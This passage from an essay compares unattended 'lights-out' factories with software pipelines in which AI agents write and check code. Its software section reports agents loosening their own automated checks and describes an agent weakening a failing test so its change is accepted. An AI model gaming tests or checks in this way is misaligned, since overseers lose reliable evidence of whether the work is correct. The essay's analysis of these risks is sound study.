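FANUC cuts robot parts from metal at its Tsukuba site in 13 separate cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. A robot finds the part with a camera, adjusts its grip to the part's size and places it in the fixture that holds it for cutting. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes preventing minor stoppages as the key to running the factory. When a camera fails to find a part, the robot tries again.

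The retry sounds trivial, but a month without people is impossible without it. Suppose that a camera misses one part in every thousand, and that a cell handles 20 parts an hour. In 720 hours the robot picks up 14,400 parts, and the chance that it never misses one is

0.999¹⁴⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.8 million.

Now suppose that a second look succeeds 99 times out of 100. Only one part in 100,000 then stops the cell, and the chance of an uninterrupted month becomes

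0.99999¹⁴⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

These rates are invented. A retry helps only with chance failures, such as a glint of light on the metal. If the part is missing or the wrong shape, the second look will fail too.

FANUC still needs few people on the machining floor. BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) quotes a description of a factory floor as big as a football field on which "you might see four people", which agrees with Tilley's figure of four workers per shift at one plant. Four is not the company's headcount, because the whole site is much larger. It had 20 factories and more than 2,700 robots by 2014, according to *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014).

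FANUC, the company that gave Shapiro the word "dark", still depends on people, mainly for assembly. FANUC says that its machining factories can run without people for long periods, including nights and weekends, but that workers and collaborative robots together assemble the heavy parts of its wire-cutting machines. In 2024 the company moved its machining of motor parts into one new factory, where machines now do set-up jobs such as changing the jaws that grip the metal. It also designed that building with its workers' environment in mind.

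### The engineering behind an empty shift

Japanese firms were not the only ones buying this kind of machinery in the 1980s. American manufacturers also installed flexible manufacturing systems, which are groups of computer-controlled machine tools, linked by automatic transport, that can switch from one part to another. In 1986 Ramchandran Jaikumar compared the systems in the two countries. Adler (1991), in *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies*, reports these differences:

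| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get a system running | 2.5 to 3 years | 1.25 to 1.75 years |
| Work needed to get it running | 25,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
| Different parts a typical system made | 10 | 93 |

At about 2,000 working hours a year, the American figures amount to four or five people working full time for nearly three years. The Japanese figures amount to two people for a year and a half, yet the systems they built could do much more than the American ones.

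Jaikumar attributed untended running to engineering work done before launch. An attendant who clears a jam every hour keeps the line going but also hides the cause of the jam. On an unattended night shift, the first jam stops production, so engineers have to find and remove the cause beforehand. That also gives the day shift a better machine. More careful preparation may have taken fewer hours in total because a fault usually takes less work to remove from a plan than from a running system.

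Adler puts much of the blame on American managers, who tended to treat new equipment as finished once installed and discouraged or even prohibited later changes. A system that nobody may modify will not go from making 10 different parts to making 93. The comparison is imperfect because American firms may have chosen more difficult parts, but that could hardly explain both a fourfold difference in hours and a ninefold difference in variety.

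### How dark is Xiaomi's phone factory?

The best-known dark factories are now in China, and the most famous belongs to the phone maker Xiaomi. It opened in 2024 in Changping, on the edge of Beijing, and cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million). New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* reported that no humans worked on the production lines and that the factory was "100% automated", but the photo caption described full automation only for "all key manufacturing processes".

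Reporters who have visited since then found the lights on and many people at work. Zhakiyanova (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*, describes bright white halls where about 220 workers oversee a 310-metre line, inspect the work and step in when something goes wrong. If all 220 are there at once, the line has about one person for every 1.4 metres. Workers also load components into the machines that fill the circuit boards, and move finished phones to the packaging equipment, according to Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*. Others clean camera lenses under a microscope. Xiaomi puts its automation rate at 81%.

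The saving in labour is still large. Schmidt's *Factory visit at Xiaomi* compares the line with a conventional one that needs 450 people to make 300 phones an hour. Xiaomi's line makes 600 with 220 people, or about four times as many per person. These numbers come from Xiaomi, which invited Schmidt and banned photography, and outsiders have not audited them. They are believable, though, because a company trying to look fully automated would have no reason to exaggerate the size of its workforce.

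The output figures are harder to believe. Xiaomi's marketing promised a phone every second, but SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* points out that the factory's 10 million phones a year would be one every 3.15 seconds. Visitors usually hear that it makes one every six seconds, which matches 600 an hour from a single line. The factory has 11 lines that supposedly run around the clock, and at that speed they would make 58 million phones a year. To make only 10 million, they would have to stand idle about five-sixths of the time. Perhaps most of the lines are slower or do only part of the job, or perhaps the factory doesn't run day and night.

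*One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025) reports Xiaomi's claim that its yield, the share of units made without a defect, is 99%, against an industry standard of 98%. At that yield, a line making 600 phones an hour produces six faulty ones an hour, which a person or an automated system has to diagnose.

Some of that work may be passing to software. In September 2026 Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, presented a system called iBrain that helps to fit the phone's back cover, where the gap on either side must be no more than 0.05 mm. Engineers used to spend about four hours tuning the machine by hand. *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее* (Jin, 2026) reports that the system now proposes settings in two minutes, and that the time to find and fix a fault on the line has fallen from two hours to three minutes. If these claims are true, they matter more than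 the 81%, because tuning and repair are the jobs that keep skilled people beside an automated line.

Other Chinese dark factories look more like Yamazaki's. In *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 武 and 洪 (2026) visit a machine tool plant in Shenyang at ten at night and find hardly anyone there. Driverless carts bring the work to more than ten huge milling machines, and robot arms load it. A manager says one person used to mind one or two machines and the automated line is 50% more productive. An AI system at the plant raises the alarm if it detects someone smoking, so people evidently do go in. At an ore-processing plant the reporters also visit, robots patrol the machinery and the staff run everything from a control room two kilometres away.

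### What the unattended factories have in common

An unattended factory can make a wide range of products, as long as its machines handle them all the same way. Fabco-Air's parts differ, but they start as metal bars that the same kind of feeder pushes into the same kind of lathe, so the company has been able to use one loading method for 18 years. In a car factory, the seats, wiring and windows each have to be handled differently.

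The process also has to be stable before people leave it. Fabco-Air tests each job during the day, with an operator watching. AMT's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from an American trade association for machine builders, warns that automating a whole plant pays off only for large volumes over a long period, because planning and validation cost so much. A shop that leaves a few lathes running overnight spends much less on both.

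Unattended machines mostly make things that a gauge can check. A probe can measure a shaft's diameter and compare it with the drawing in seconds, as often as the owner likes. The check is independent of the machine that made the part, and it gives the same result day or night. Where quality is harder to measure, factories tend to keep people, as Xiaomi and Philips have.

Much of the wear in metal cutting is predictable. AMT recommends giving each machine several spare tools, which it can switch to at set intervals or when a probe detects a problem. IBM's keyboard factory, which ran day and night, set aside time for scheduled maintenance. Machines also need a way to stop quickly when a sudden fault occurs. AMT warns that without one, a fault can damage the machine and leave thousands of dollars' worth of scrap.

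Keeping stock between machines stops a fault from spreading, and so does arranging them to work independently. If one of FANUC's 13 cells at Tsukuba stops, the other 12 can keep running. The hundred machines that ran only 37% of the time in a single line would produce 99% of their full output if they worked in parallel.

Finally, people work in these factories at other hours. They load the metal, test new jobs, replace worn tools and inspect the finished parts. This limits the damage a fault can do. If nothing checks the parts, a lathe that starts making a bad one every five minutes at midnight will have made 96 by 8 a.m., and more than 8,000 after an unattended month.

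## What did factories that kept people on the line gain?

When its thread breaks, a power loom will keep weaving spoiled cloth, much as an unwatched lathe will keep cutting bad parts. In 1896 the Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded the Toyota car company, developed a loom that stopped itself when the thread broke. He also devised a simple marker that popped up to call the worker. Shook (2009) writes in *How NUMMI Changed Its Culture* that one person could then look after several dozen looms, because nobody had to watch a loom that was running well.

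Toyota made this principle one of the two pillars of its production system. It is called jidoka, or "automation with a human touch": a machine or worker stops the process as soon as something is abnormal, so that a person can find the cause. On a car assembly line it works like this:

1. A worker or a sensor detects something abnormal, such as a bolt that will not tighten or a job that is running late.
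2. The worker pulls a cord, or the machine stops itself.
3. A number lights up on a board called the andon, which tells the team leader where to go.
4. The worker and the team leader put the car right.
5. The team finds out why the fault happened and removes the cause.

When a worker pulls the cord, the line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, and stops there only if the team leader lets it, explains Shook, who helped Toyota train American workers in the 1980s. The leader has to arrive within the time each job takes, about a minute. When GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give workers the right to stop the line, Toyota answered that workers would have "the obligation to stop whenever they find a problem".

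In 1995 Shook saw the alternative at an American company's plant near Detroit. A worker fitted the wrong part to a car and noticed just after the car had moved on. There was no cord and no team leader nearby, only a red button 30 paces away that would have shut down the whole line. The worker did nothing, and the car continued down the line with the wrong part.

### Why stop a whole line for one bad clip?

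At first, stopping a line for a small fault takes much more labour than repairing the fault later. If 300 people work on a line, stopping it for one minute loses 300 minutes of labour, or five hours. Letting the car go and repairing it later takes perhaps half an hour. If a badly shaped clip turns up on four cars a shift, stopping for every clip loses 20 hours of labour a shift, whereas the repairs would take two.

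If the team finds and fixes the cause of the bad clips after five shifts, the stops will have taken 100 hours in total. The plant then saves two hours of repairs per shift, so it makes up the lost time after 50 shifts. If the team leader solves nine in ten problems before the line halts, the stops take only 10 hours and the plant makes up the time after five shifts. These numbers are invented, but they show that the gain comes from removing causes. A plant that stopped for every bad clip without looking for the cause would keep losing 20 hours a shift. When the team does look for causes, the line stops often at first, while the team works through the most common faults, and then less and less.

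*Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) uses the same reasoning to explain why Toyota kept so little spare stock. Buffers of spare stock contain a breakdown, but they also let everyone put off dealing with it. FANUC needs them in its unattended factories because nobody is there at night to respond. Toyota could manage with much less because a team leader was always less than a minute away. The drawback is that one late delivery can shut the plant, and the paper calls such a system "fragile".

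Jidoka also gives a reason for the Japanese rule of stabilising a process before automating it. At Toyota, people first do a job by hand until anyone could do it and recognise when it is going wrong. Otherwise the engineers would not know what the machine should stop for. (The same question arises when a team has to decide when an AI agent must stop and ask.)

### The same workers under new management

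The best-known American trial of these methods took place in Fremont, California, in the building where Tesla later tried to automate the Model 3. GM closed the plant in 1982, when about a quarter of the workforce was absent on a typical day and more than 700 formal grievances were unresolved. It reopened in 1984 as NUMMI (New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc.), a joint venture in which Toyota designed the car and ran the factory. About 85% of the workers came from the old plant, and the same union represented them.

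*The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports that Toyota mainly changed how people worked. The old plant had 82 industrial engineers specifying how to do each job, and NUMMI had none. Its teams of workers wrote the instructions themselves, in great detail, and revised them whenever they found a better way. Anyone doing the job had to follow the current version to the second.

John Krafcik, who had worked at NUMMI as a quality engineer, compared it with two GM plants and with Takaoka, the Toyota plant in Japan on which it was modelled. Adler reports his figures:

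| Plant | Hours of labour per car | Adjusted hours | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham | 40.7 | 30.8 | 2.1–3.0 |
| GM Fremont (1978) | 43.1 | about 29 | 2.6–3.0 |
| NUMMI (1986) | 20.8 | 19.6 | 3.6–3.8 |
| Toyota Takaoka | 18.0 | 18.0 | 3.8–4.0 |

The adjusted hours allow for differences in the size of the car, its optional equipment, the number of welds, how many of those welds were made by machine, and rest breaks. (Adler prints 48.5 adjusted hours for Fremont, but the two parts of that figure add up to 29.1.) The reliability scores come from *Consumer Reports*, and higher is better. The adjusted figures, which are fairer, suggest that NUMMI needed about a third less labour than the GM plants, while the unadjusted figures suggest it needed half as much.

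Adler writes that by 1986 NUMMI was more productive than any other GM plant, which would include Detroit-Hamtramck. The University of Texas at Austin makes the weaker claim that NUMMI matched GM's high-technology plants. Even equal productivity would reflect badly on GM's programme, because NUMMI achieved it without the robots.

Several other things could explain NUMMI's success. Losing their jobs had frightened the workers. Forty percent of those GM laid off at Fremont were still unemployed at the end of 1983, and one worker told Adler that "it's still fear tactics that drive this place". However, George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, pointed out that plenty of plants had closed and reopened without improving, because their managers carried on as before. Selective hiring is a weaker explanation, since NUMMI rehired the whole union leadership and well-known militants.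 The car's design probably did matter, because NUMMI built a version of the Corolla, which Toyota was already making in Japan and had designed to be easy to assemble.

Everyone Adler spoke to agreed that these gains also meant working harder than they had under GM, though even the critics generally preferred the new system. *Point/Counterpoint*, a published exchange about NUMMI and Volvo's small-scale plant at Uddevalla, disputes the idea that minutely standardised, repetitive jobs are the only efficient way to employ people on such work.

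NUMMI's lead did not last. In 2003 it needed 22.65 hours per car and GM's Lordstown plant needed 21.38, according to The Vindicator's *Top Plants*, though these figures don't adjust for differences between the cars. By then GM had adopted some of Toyota's methods. Automotive Design & Production credits andon, worker involvement and problem solving, among other things, for Hamtramck's later drop in hours per car, so the methods that worked at NUMMI also worked in a highly automated factory.

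### What mattered more, robots or organisation?

Four plants are too few to separate the effect of work organisation from other factors. Krafcik's comparison grew into the International Assembly Plant Study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which by 1990 had survey data from 70 plants belonging to 24 companies. MacDuffie and Krafcik analysed the 62 that made ordinary rather than luxury cars.

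The researchers measured productivity as the hours of work needed for a standard set of tasks, and quality as the number of buyer-reported defects that an assembly plant could have caused. They measured automation as the share of welding, painting and assembly steps done by machines. They also built an index of work organisation. A plant scored highly if it kept little spare stock and little space for repairs, and if its workers were organised in teams, rotated between jobs, inspected their own work, received regular training and suggested improvements. The researchers called high-scoring plants "lean".

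The table shows the correlation of each measure with hours and defects. A correlation of −1 would mean that hours or defects fell in an exact straight line as the measure rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The square of the correlation, in brackets, is the share of the variation in hours or defects between plants that the measure accounts for on its own.

| | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
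|---|---|---|
| Automation | −0.67 (45%) | −0.41 (17%) |
| Work organisation | −0.59 (35%) | −0.63 (40%) |

Automation predicted how much labour a plant used slightly better than organisation did, but organisation was a much better predictor of how well the plant built cars. Adler had reported from an earlier sample of 47 plants that procedures explained far more of the differences in productivity than automation did, but the larger sample does not support that.

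MacDuffie and Krafcik also divided the plants into four groups:

| | Traditional organisation | Lean organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 41 hours, 104 defects | 35 hours, 73 defects |
| More automated | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

These averages give little support to their conclusion that a lean system is necessary for using a lot of automation effectively. The more automated plants used 11 fewer hours than the less automated ones under traditional organisation, and 13 fewer under lean organisation. The difference in defects was 25 under traditional organisation and 24 under lean. So the advantages of automation and lean organisation roughly add together, and neither seems to depend much on the other, although very few plants were both lean and lightly automated.

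The comparison of the best plants is more persuasive. Six plants were outstanding in both productivity and quality. They had automated 36% of their steps, only a little more than the 32% at plants that were productive but built cars badly. But the six scored 82 out of 100 on the organisation index, while the others scored 35.

### Limits of comparing plants

A correlation across plants cannot show that lean organisation caused the better results. A plant that already runs smoothly can operate with little spare stock, so good results may also have helped plants become lean. MacDuffie and Krafcik believed, from their visits, that the best companies had become lean before they automated, but their data came from a single point in time. Automation and hours are also partly linked by definition, because a step that a machine performs needs no direct labour.

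Some cars are easier to build than others, and MacDuffie and Pil (1995), in *The International Assembly Plant Study*, acknowledge that they could not adjust for this in final assembly, where it matters most. The six outstanding plants also all belonged to Japanese companies, so anything else those companies had in common, such as better suppliers, could have produced the same pattern. MacDuffie and Pil reply that plants differed greatly within each country. The best plant in Japan needed 13.2 hours per car and the worst needed 25.9, so being Japanese was not enough to make a plant efficient.

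Later figures suggest that a company could catch up without copying Toyota. Between 1989 and 1993–94, the American companies' plants in North America cut their average from 24.9 hours to 21.7, while plants in Japan barely improved, from 16.8 to 16.2. MacDuffie and Pil's *Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study* attributes many of the American gains to streamlining fairly traditional methods.

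None of these plants was close to lights-out. They all had people on the line, and the average plant had automated only 1% or 2% of final assembly. The study can therefore compare ways of combining people with machines, but it doesn't show how a car plant would perform without people.

### Toyota and Mercedes-Benz take robots out

Toyota did not always follow its own advice. During the boom of the late 1980s it was short of workers, and many of its young recruits left, according to *'We Will Construct Our Assembly Line' (II)* (1999). Automation looked like a solution. *From Fixed to Flexible* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1996) describes an experiment with highly advanced automation at Toyota's No. 4 plant in Tahara, and reports that the company relied less on automation at its next plants.

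Toyota instead tried to make the work more attractive and to spend less on equipment. At its Kyushu plant, which opened in 1992, workers put the bolts in and turned them lightly, then a machine tightened them fully. MacDuffie and Pil call this "automation assist". Elsewhere, carts of tools and parts rolled along beside the car so that workers didn't have to keep walking back for them. Engineers and workers often designed these cheap carts together, and the carts became popular enough to get nicknames such as "line-side limos".

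Toyota also changed its mind about spare stock. WardsAuto's *Motomachi marvel* reported that when Toyota rebuilt a line at its Motomachi plant for the RAV4, it divided the line into five segments with small buffers between them, so that one could stop without halting the others. Workers could still pull the cord, but in the example of the bad clip, a one-minute stop would lose one hour of labour instead of five.

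In 2016, Mercedes-Benz replaced some of the large robots at its S-Class plant in Sindelfingen, Germany, with people, who often worked beside smaller, more flexible machines. Buyers could choose from so many combinations of trim and equipment that the robots could not keep up, whereas a person can just pick up a different part. Harbour and Schmidt describe this as a general problem in *Tomorrow's Factories Will Need Better Processes, Not Just Better Robots*. Most car factories build several models at once in proportions that keep changing, and reprogramming the machines to follow each day's schedule would be expensive, if it were possible at all.

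### Can a factory automate and stay flexible?

Armstrong and Shah, who run MIT's research programme on the future of work, call the trade-off that Mercedes-Benz gave up "zero-sum automation". A company gets more out of a repetitive process by automating it, but makes the process harder and more expensive to change. "Positive-sum automation" raises productivity and preserves flexibility. Shah told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the zero-sum mistake is "nearly ubiquitous".

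Armstrong and Shah propose three remedies, and Armstrong (2022), in *Positive-Sum Automation?*, gives an example of the thinking behind each.

The first lesson is to build machines that line workers can program and correct themselves. Armstrong describes a robot that was meant to hold heavy scientific equipment while a technician installed delicate sensors. The division of labour was sensible, but the robot went unused because it was too hard to reprogram to suit the technician.

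The second is to let the people who do the work help decide what to automate. A hospital system wanted to automate its paperwork but had no software experts, so it would have had to depend on consultants. Training its own staff to program the tools could save labour and let the hospital system change them later.

The third is to use a measure that accounts for the time a machine takes to switch between tasks. Managers will not notice this time if they count only how fast the machine does one task. One factory that makes many products in small numbers pays its workers a bonus based on the total hours its automated machines spend cutting metal. Every hour lost to a changeover reduces the bonus, so the workers have a reason to shorten changeovers.

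These examples from factory visits do not show how often the remedies work. They do match the MIT plant study in that the companies best known for giving responsibility to their workers also used the most robots. In 1993–94, Japanese companies' plants had about 6.8 robots for each car they made per hour, and American companies' plants had 3.2.

### Is the mixed factory only a stage?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that people remain in car plants only because robots are not yet good enough. On that view, a hybrid design, which automates some steps and deliberately keeps people at others, is a temporary stage before a dark factory.

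The paint shop supports the sceptic. MacDuffie and Pil put its average level of automation at 39% in 1993–94, and Harbour and Schmidt put it at over 90% in most mature markets by 2018. They may not have counted the same tasks, but that can't explain all of such a large change. MacDuffie and Pil also report that more automation went with fewer defects by 1993–94, even after they allowed for work practices, though it had not in 1989. The 1989 claim presumably also rests on adjusted figures, given the correlation of −0.41. They suggest that companies had learned which machines to keep. Some equipment had failed up to 30% of the time, so plants ran overtime or even a third shift to make up for it, and many plants had since thrown such machines out.

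Final assembly has changed much less. It employed about 60% of a car plant's production workers in 1993–94 and about two-thirds in 2018. Its share would rise as robots took over jobs elsewhere, even if assembly needed no more people than before, but the figures do show where automation had stalled. GM recently installed 50 robots to attach body panels at Factory Zero, a small step in automating assembly.

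Counting robots will not settle the question because, as *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers* warns, such counts rarely distinguish enough between kinds of automation to be useful. One robot may replace a worker, while another only holds a door for one. The record so far suggests that the sceptic is right about many individual steps, which people did until a machine could do them reliably. It gives much less support to the idea that whole car plants are becoming lights-out factories, because after forty years most of the workers are still in the part of the plant where the products vary most.

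Toyota expects to go on automating. Kawai, a board member who came up through the factory, told Roland Berger's *On being human* that "we always start with manual work" and that people who know the job will train the robots. If he is right, a company that removes its skilled workers too early also loses the people who could train its next robots.

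## How much does making software resemble running a factory?

A car plant builds the same few models thousands of times, but a program only has to be written once. If the two kinds of work differ enough, the record of lights-out factories is a poor guide to software.

### Is writing code design or production?

Programmers raised this objection long before agents existed. *What Is Software Design?* (Reeves, 1992) argued that source code is the design of a program, because only the source code is complete enough for someone else to build from. The compiler then builds the program at almost no cost. Programmers revise or rewrite even small pieces of code during testing. No manufacturer would tolerate the resulting rework rate of over 100%, but designers are expected to need revisions.

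In *What everyone gets wrong about AI*, Marcano applies the argument to agents. Many teams already have a build pipeline that automatically compiles, tests and packages new code, and often releases it, with nobody watching. Marcano considers this pipeline the real dark factory and groups agents with the engineers who supply it with designs. If Marcano is right, a team that stops reading its agents' code is taking a bolder step than a manufacturer that runs its factory unattended. Fabco-Air's lathes cut metal all night from drawings that a person has approved, but this team approves its code, the equivalent of those drawings, without reading it.

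The objection is right about copying, but software teams do produce changes over and over, as Wilger replies in *Somebody has to design the factory*. Each change is different, but all must meet the same conditions: someone has defined what the change should do, there is evidence that it does so without breaking anything else, and someone other than its author has examined it. These conditions serve the same purpose as tolerances in a car plant, which let a part fit without a worker filing it by hand. An agent that weakens a failing test to get its change accepted is like a worker filing a part to make it fit. Wilger wants the pipeline to stop at that point and ask a person, which is close to Toyota's jidoka.

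*The Case for Software Factories* (Greenfield, 2004) similarly distinguishes economies of scale, which come from making many copies of one design, from economies of scope, which come from using the same parts, tools and methods for many similar designs. Developers can expect only economies of scope, so a shop like Fabco-Air is a better comparison for software than a car plant.

Fabco-Air's varied work can run unattended because the machines handle every part alike and a gauge can check the result. Software easily meets the first condition, since every change is text that goes through the same tools. It often fails the second, because a specification for a new feature defines the result much less completely than a drawing defines a shaft. Most new software has neither an existing application to copy nor a complete formal specification, which states the required behaviour in a language that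 a machine can check. The best recent results in fully automatic coding relied on one or the other, according to *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026).

Brier, in *Software companies will outperform software factories*, worries less about buggy code than about agents building the wrong features, which no gauge can detect. Even the standard for a good code review is unsettled. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) points out that tests of AI reviewers usually compare their comments with human reviewers' comments, although an AI reviewer may raise valid points that the humans missed.

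### What earlier software factories standardised

Several companies tried to make this kind of design work repeatable, though people still wrote the programs. Hitachi opened a software factory in 1969, and Toshiba, NEC and Fujitsu followed in the 1970s. *The Software Factory* (Cusumano, 1992) describes how they standardised methods and tools, collected data on costs and defects, and built libraries of reusable code.

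Toshiba's factory mostly made one kind of product, control software for power stations and other industrial plants, so it could reuse a great deal of code. Programmers had to add a certain number of reusable modules to a library each month, and managers agreed to productivity targets they could not meet without reuse. Between 1979 and 1985, the share of delivered code that came from existing software rose from 13% to 48%.

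Each person delivered 1,390 lines a month in 1976 and 3,130 in 1985. If the reuse rate in 1976 was about the same as in 1979, new code per person rose only from about 1,200 lines a month to 1,600, and most of the gain came from reused code. Quality improved even more, with major faults after final testing falling from 7–20 per thousand lines to 0.05–0.2.

The factories had more trouble when jobs differed. Hitachi tried to use one process for both operating systems and customers' business programs, but had to develop separate standards for each. At the System Development Corporation in California, managers said all but one of about ten projects were finished on time and within budget. The exception was a system for the Los Angeles police, which was an unfamiliar kind of project. Writing the specification took at least a year longer than planned, which left the factory's programmers idle. Project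 managers also preferred to build their own software, and the factory fell into disuse.

Fujitsu started its factory with a narrower job, converting existing programs to run on its new machines. This worked well enough that Fujitsu later had the factory write new programs from specifications prepared elsewhere. Many of these projects needed close contact with the customer, so Fujitsu let the factory's staff do more of the design. The factory ended up with about 75% of its group's conversion work but only about 20% of the new applications. A converted program has to do what the old one did, so the old program can be used to check the new one. Recent AI results have relied on this sort of check.

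The Japanese companies' emphasis on quality lasted. Cusumano's *The Puzzle of Japanese Software* reports a 2003 comparison in which customers found a median of 0.02 defects per thousand lines of code in 27 Japanese projects and 0.40 in 31 American ones. But apart from video games, Japan exported little software. Cusumano suspects that the low defect rate partly reflects a rigid style that discouraged experiments, though the data cannot show this.

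Aaen, Bøtcher and Mathiassen concluded in *Software Factories* that a software organisation should rely mainly on professional skill and use standard procedures as a supplement. Herzwurm, Mellis and Schmolling write in *Software Factory* that the idea of a software factory fell into disrepute as people increasingly took it to mean automation, because the results fell so far short of expectations. The dark software factory revives that narrow meaning of the term. It also depends on getting a good specification from outside, which is where the System Development Corporation got stuck.

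### Perfect copies and permanent mistakes

A fault in a software release goes to every user because all the copies are identical, whereas a fault in a car plant affects only the cars built before somebody corrects it. Finding software faults before release is therefore very important. A repair can reach every user as quickly as the fault did, while a carmaker has to recall each car.

In *Instant Software Factories*, Jiang and Lysenko (2026) followed about 30 agents that maintained a tool for applying security patches. People approved nearly all the changes, so this was not a dark factory. Over 17 days, the agents supposedly fixed 450 problems, but at least 25 of the fixes turned out to be incorrect. Bug-hunting agents and others reported 22 of these within a day. Fixes typically waited about four days for a release, which gave the team time to correct 14 before users got them. Seven went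 out uncorrected. The wait worked like buffer stock between machines in a factory. A pipeline that released every change immediately would have sent out all 25.

A team can usually undo a bad change within minutes by restoring the previous version. In the online shop with the faulty address page, this would stop customers from redirecting other people's parcels, but it wouldn't bring back a parcel that had already gone to a stranger. A team also can't take back a leaked password or a payment, or restore deleted data without a backup.

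*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns that a pipeline's records can become wrong when an outside system completes an action later. For example, a pipeline may record a payment as failed after the bank has accepted it, and an agent that tries again may pay twice. FANUC's robots, by contrast, can safely try again when a camera misses a part, because the miss changes nothing.

### Exact materials, changeable workers

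Code is exact and does not wear out, so an agent pipeline avoids much of the difficulty that made robots fail in final assembly, such as floppy mats and crooked threads. But an agent is less consistent than a factory robot. Marcano notes that an agent given the same instructions twice may write two different programs. Fabco-Air can test a job during the day and repeat it all night, whereas an agent's next change is a new job, so past success is weaker evidence that it will work.

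A program's surroundings also change, as when customers want something new or a supplier alters a component. CodeWisdom's *Awe and Harness* (2026), from a software research team at Fudan University, adds that once a program has enough users, some will depend on behaviour its makers never promised. A small edit can then break something far from the code that was changed. At one company, testing everything after a change takes a week.

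Software also faces attackers, who can trigger a rare defect on purpose. A lathe that makes one bad part in a million will keep making bad parts only rarely, but an attacker who finds the one input in a million that gets past a login check can use it repeatedly.

Agents can also change the checks on their own work, whereas a lathe cannot adjust the gauge that measures what it makes. In the project Jiang and Lysenko studied, agents wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the automated checks, and seven of those 40 loosened a check. Agents also filed 95% of the new problem reports, so they largely set their own workload. People reviewed the changes to the checks, and Jiang and Lysenko found no sign of deliberate cheating. Still, a rising count of finished work could mean only that agents are finding more to do or facing easier checks.

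Software's most important advantage over a factory may be how quickly its tools improve. A robot line stays much the same for years, while AI models become able to finish longer tasks within months. A team can switch to a new model without writing off a building full of machinery. It can also improve the harness and keep the same model. The software company LangChain raised its coding agent's score on one benchmark from 52.8% to 66.5% this way, according to CodeWisdom. A pipeline's failure at a job is therefore weak evidence that it will fail at the same job six months later.

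Rapid change has drawbacks, however, as General Motors and Tesla found. In the factory that Jiang and Lysenko observed, the maintainer changed the agents' instructions 16 times in about two weeks. Changing a process this often leaves little time to establish that one version runs reliably before the next replaces it.

### Which stories get told?

Journalists probably cover a larger share of automation failures than successes, which makes factory automation look less successful than it is. Tesla's flufferbot, for example, is much better known than Fabco-Air. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 companies automate and 80 succeed. If journalists write about half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, readers will hear about ten failures and four successes, and an 80% success rate will look like 29%.

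Stories about AI coding may be too favourable. CodeWisdom warns about sellers of tools and courses, media outlets that want attention, and successful developers who generalise too far from their own projects. Something similar happened with earlier software factories. Engineers at the System Development Corporation published papers on their factory in 1975 and 1977, but the company did not publicise the problems that followed. Fujitsu later ran into similar problems.

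There are also few cases. The main exception is MIT's survey of 70 car plants, none of which was lights-out. Jiang and Lysenko studied only two factories, both in one organisation, for little more than two weeks each. These studies are therefore better evidence of how automation fails than of how often it fails.

### Five predictions

If software pipelines go wrong in the same ways as factories, five things should happen.

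1. Unattended work will succeed first where the job is narrow and a machine can check the result. Metal cutting ran overnight long before anyone automated much of car assembly, and Fujitsu's factory did better at conversions than at new programs. Shrivu, in *Designing Software for Software Factories*, who builds such a pipeline at a business software company, finds that it works best on well-designed existing products and advises against starting a new product that way. This prediction is wrong if dark pipelines turn out to be just as reliable on new, loosely specified products.

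2. Labour will move to maintenance and checking. At Ford's Highland Park plant in 1914, 871 skilled workers designed, built and arranged the equipment that almost 13,000 people used, according to Wilger. Shrivu similarly expects engineers to spend their time on tests and written rules for agents instead of on features. If the total hours people spend on each working change fall almost to zero, including the time for tests, tools and repairs, the labour will have disappeared instead of moving.

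3. Faults will surface late unless something stops the line. The stop need not come from a person, since agents made most of the early reports of wrong fixes in the factory that Jiang and Lysenko studied. However, that count leaves out any fault nobody had found by day 17. The evidence against this prediction would be pipelines with no stopping rule that catch serious faults as early as pipelines with one.

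4. People who only monitor the work will lose the ability to step in. The factory evidence here is thin. Workers at Hamtramck had to wait for a contractor's technicians, and Toyota wants people to learn a job by hand before they automate it, but neither case measured a loss of skill. Jiang and Lysenko report that one reviewer approved 502 changes without asking for a single alteration, which may mean that the reviewer had stopped looking closely or that the faults were hard to see. A fair test would compare people who had only supervised agents for a year with colleagues who still worked on the code. If both groups diagnosed failures equally fast, the prediction would be wrong.

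5. Teams that automate too much will return to hybrid designs, as General Motors, Tesla, Toyota and Mercedes-Benz did. Selection weakens this prediction most, because a famous company's retreat makes a good story. Hamtramck also ended up with far more robots than it opened with, so a retreat need not last. Some teams never remove the person in the first place: *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a pipeline at the software company Vercel that accepts no change without a human maintainer's approval. The prediction fails if teams that get into trouble without a review gate recover by improving their models and checks, and still have nobody reading the code years later.

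## What happened when software teams stopped reading the code?

In July and August 2025, small teams at StrongDM, HumanLayer and OpenAI each stopped reading the code their agents wrote. HumanLayer threw its code away within months, while the other two teams reported success. All three stories come from people selling something that their story helps advertise. More independent evidence comes from the SlopCodeBench benchmark, which measures what happens to a program when an agent keeps adding to it.

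### StrongDM's two rules

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use which of a company's systems. In July 2025, co-founder Justin McCarthy formed a three-person team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. McCarthy (2026) gives the team's two rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: people must not write code, and they must not review it.

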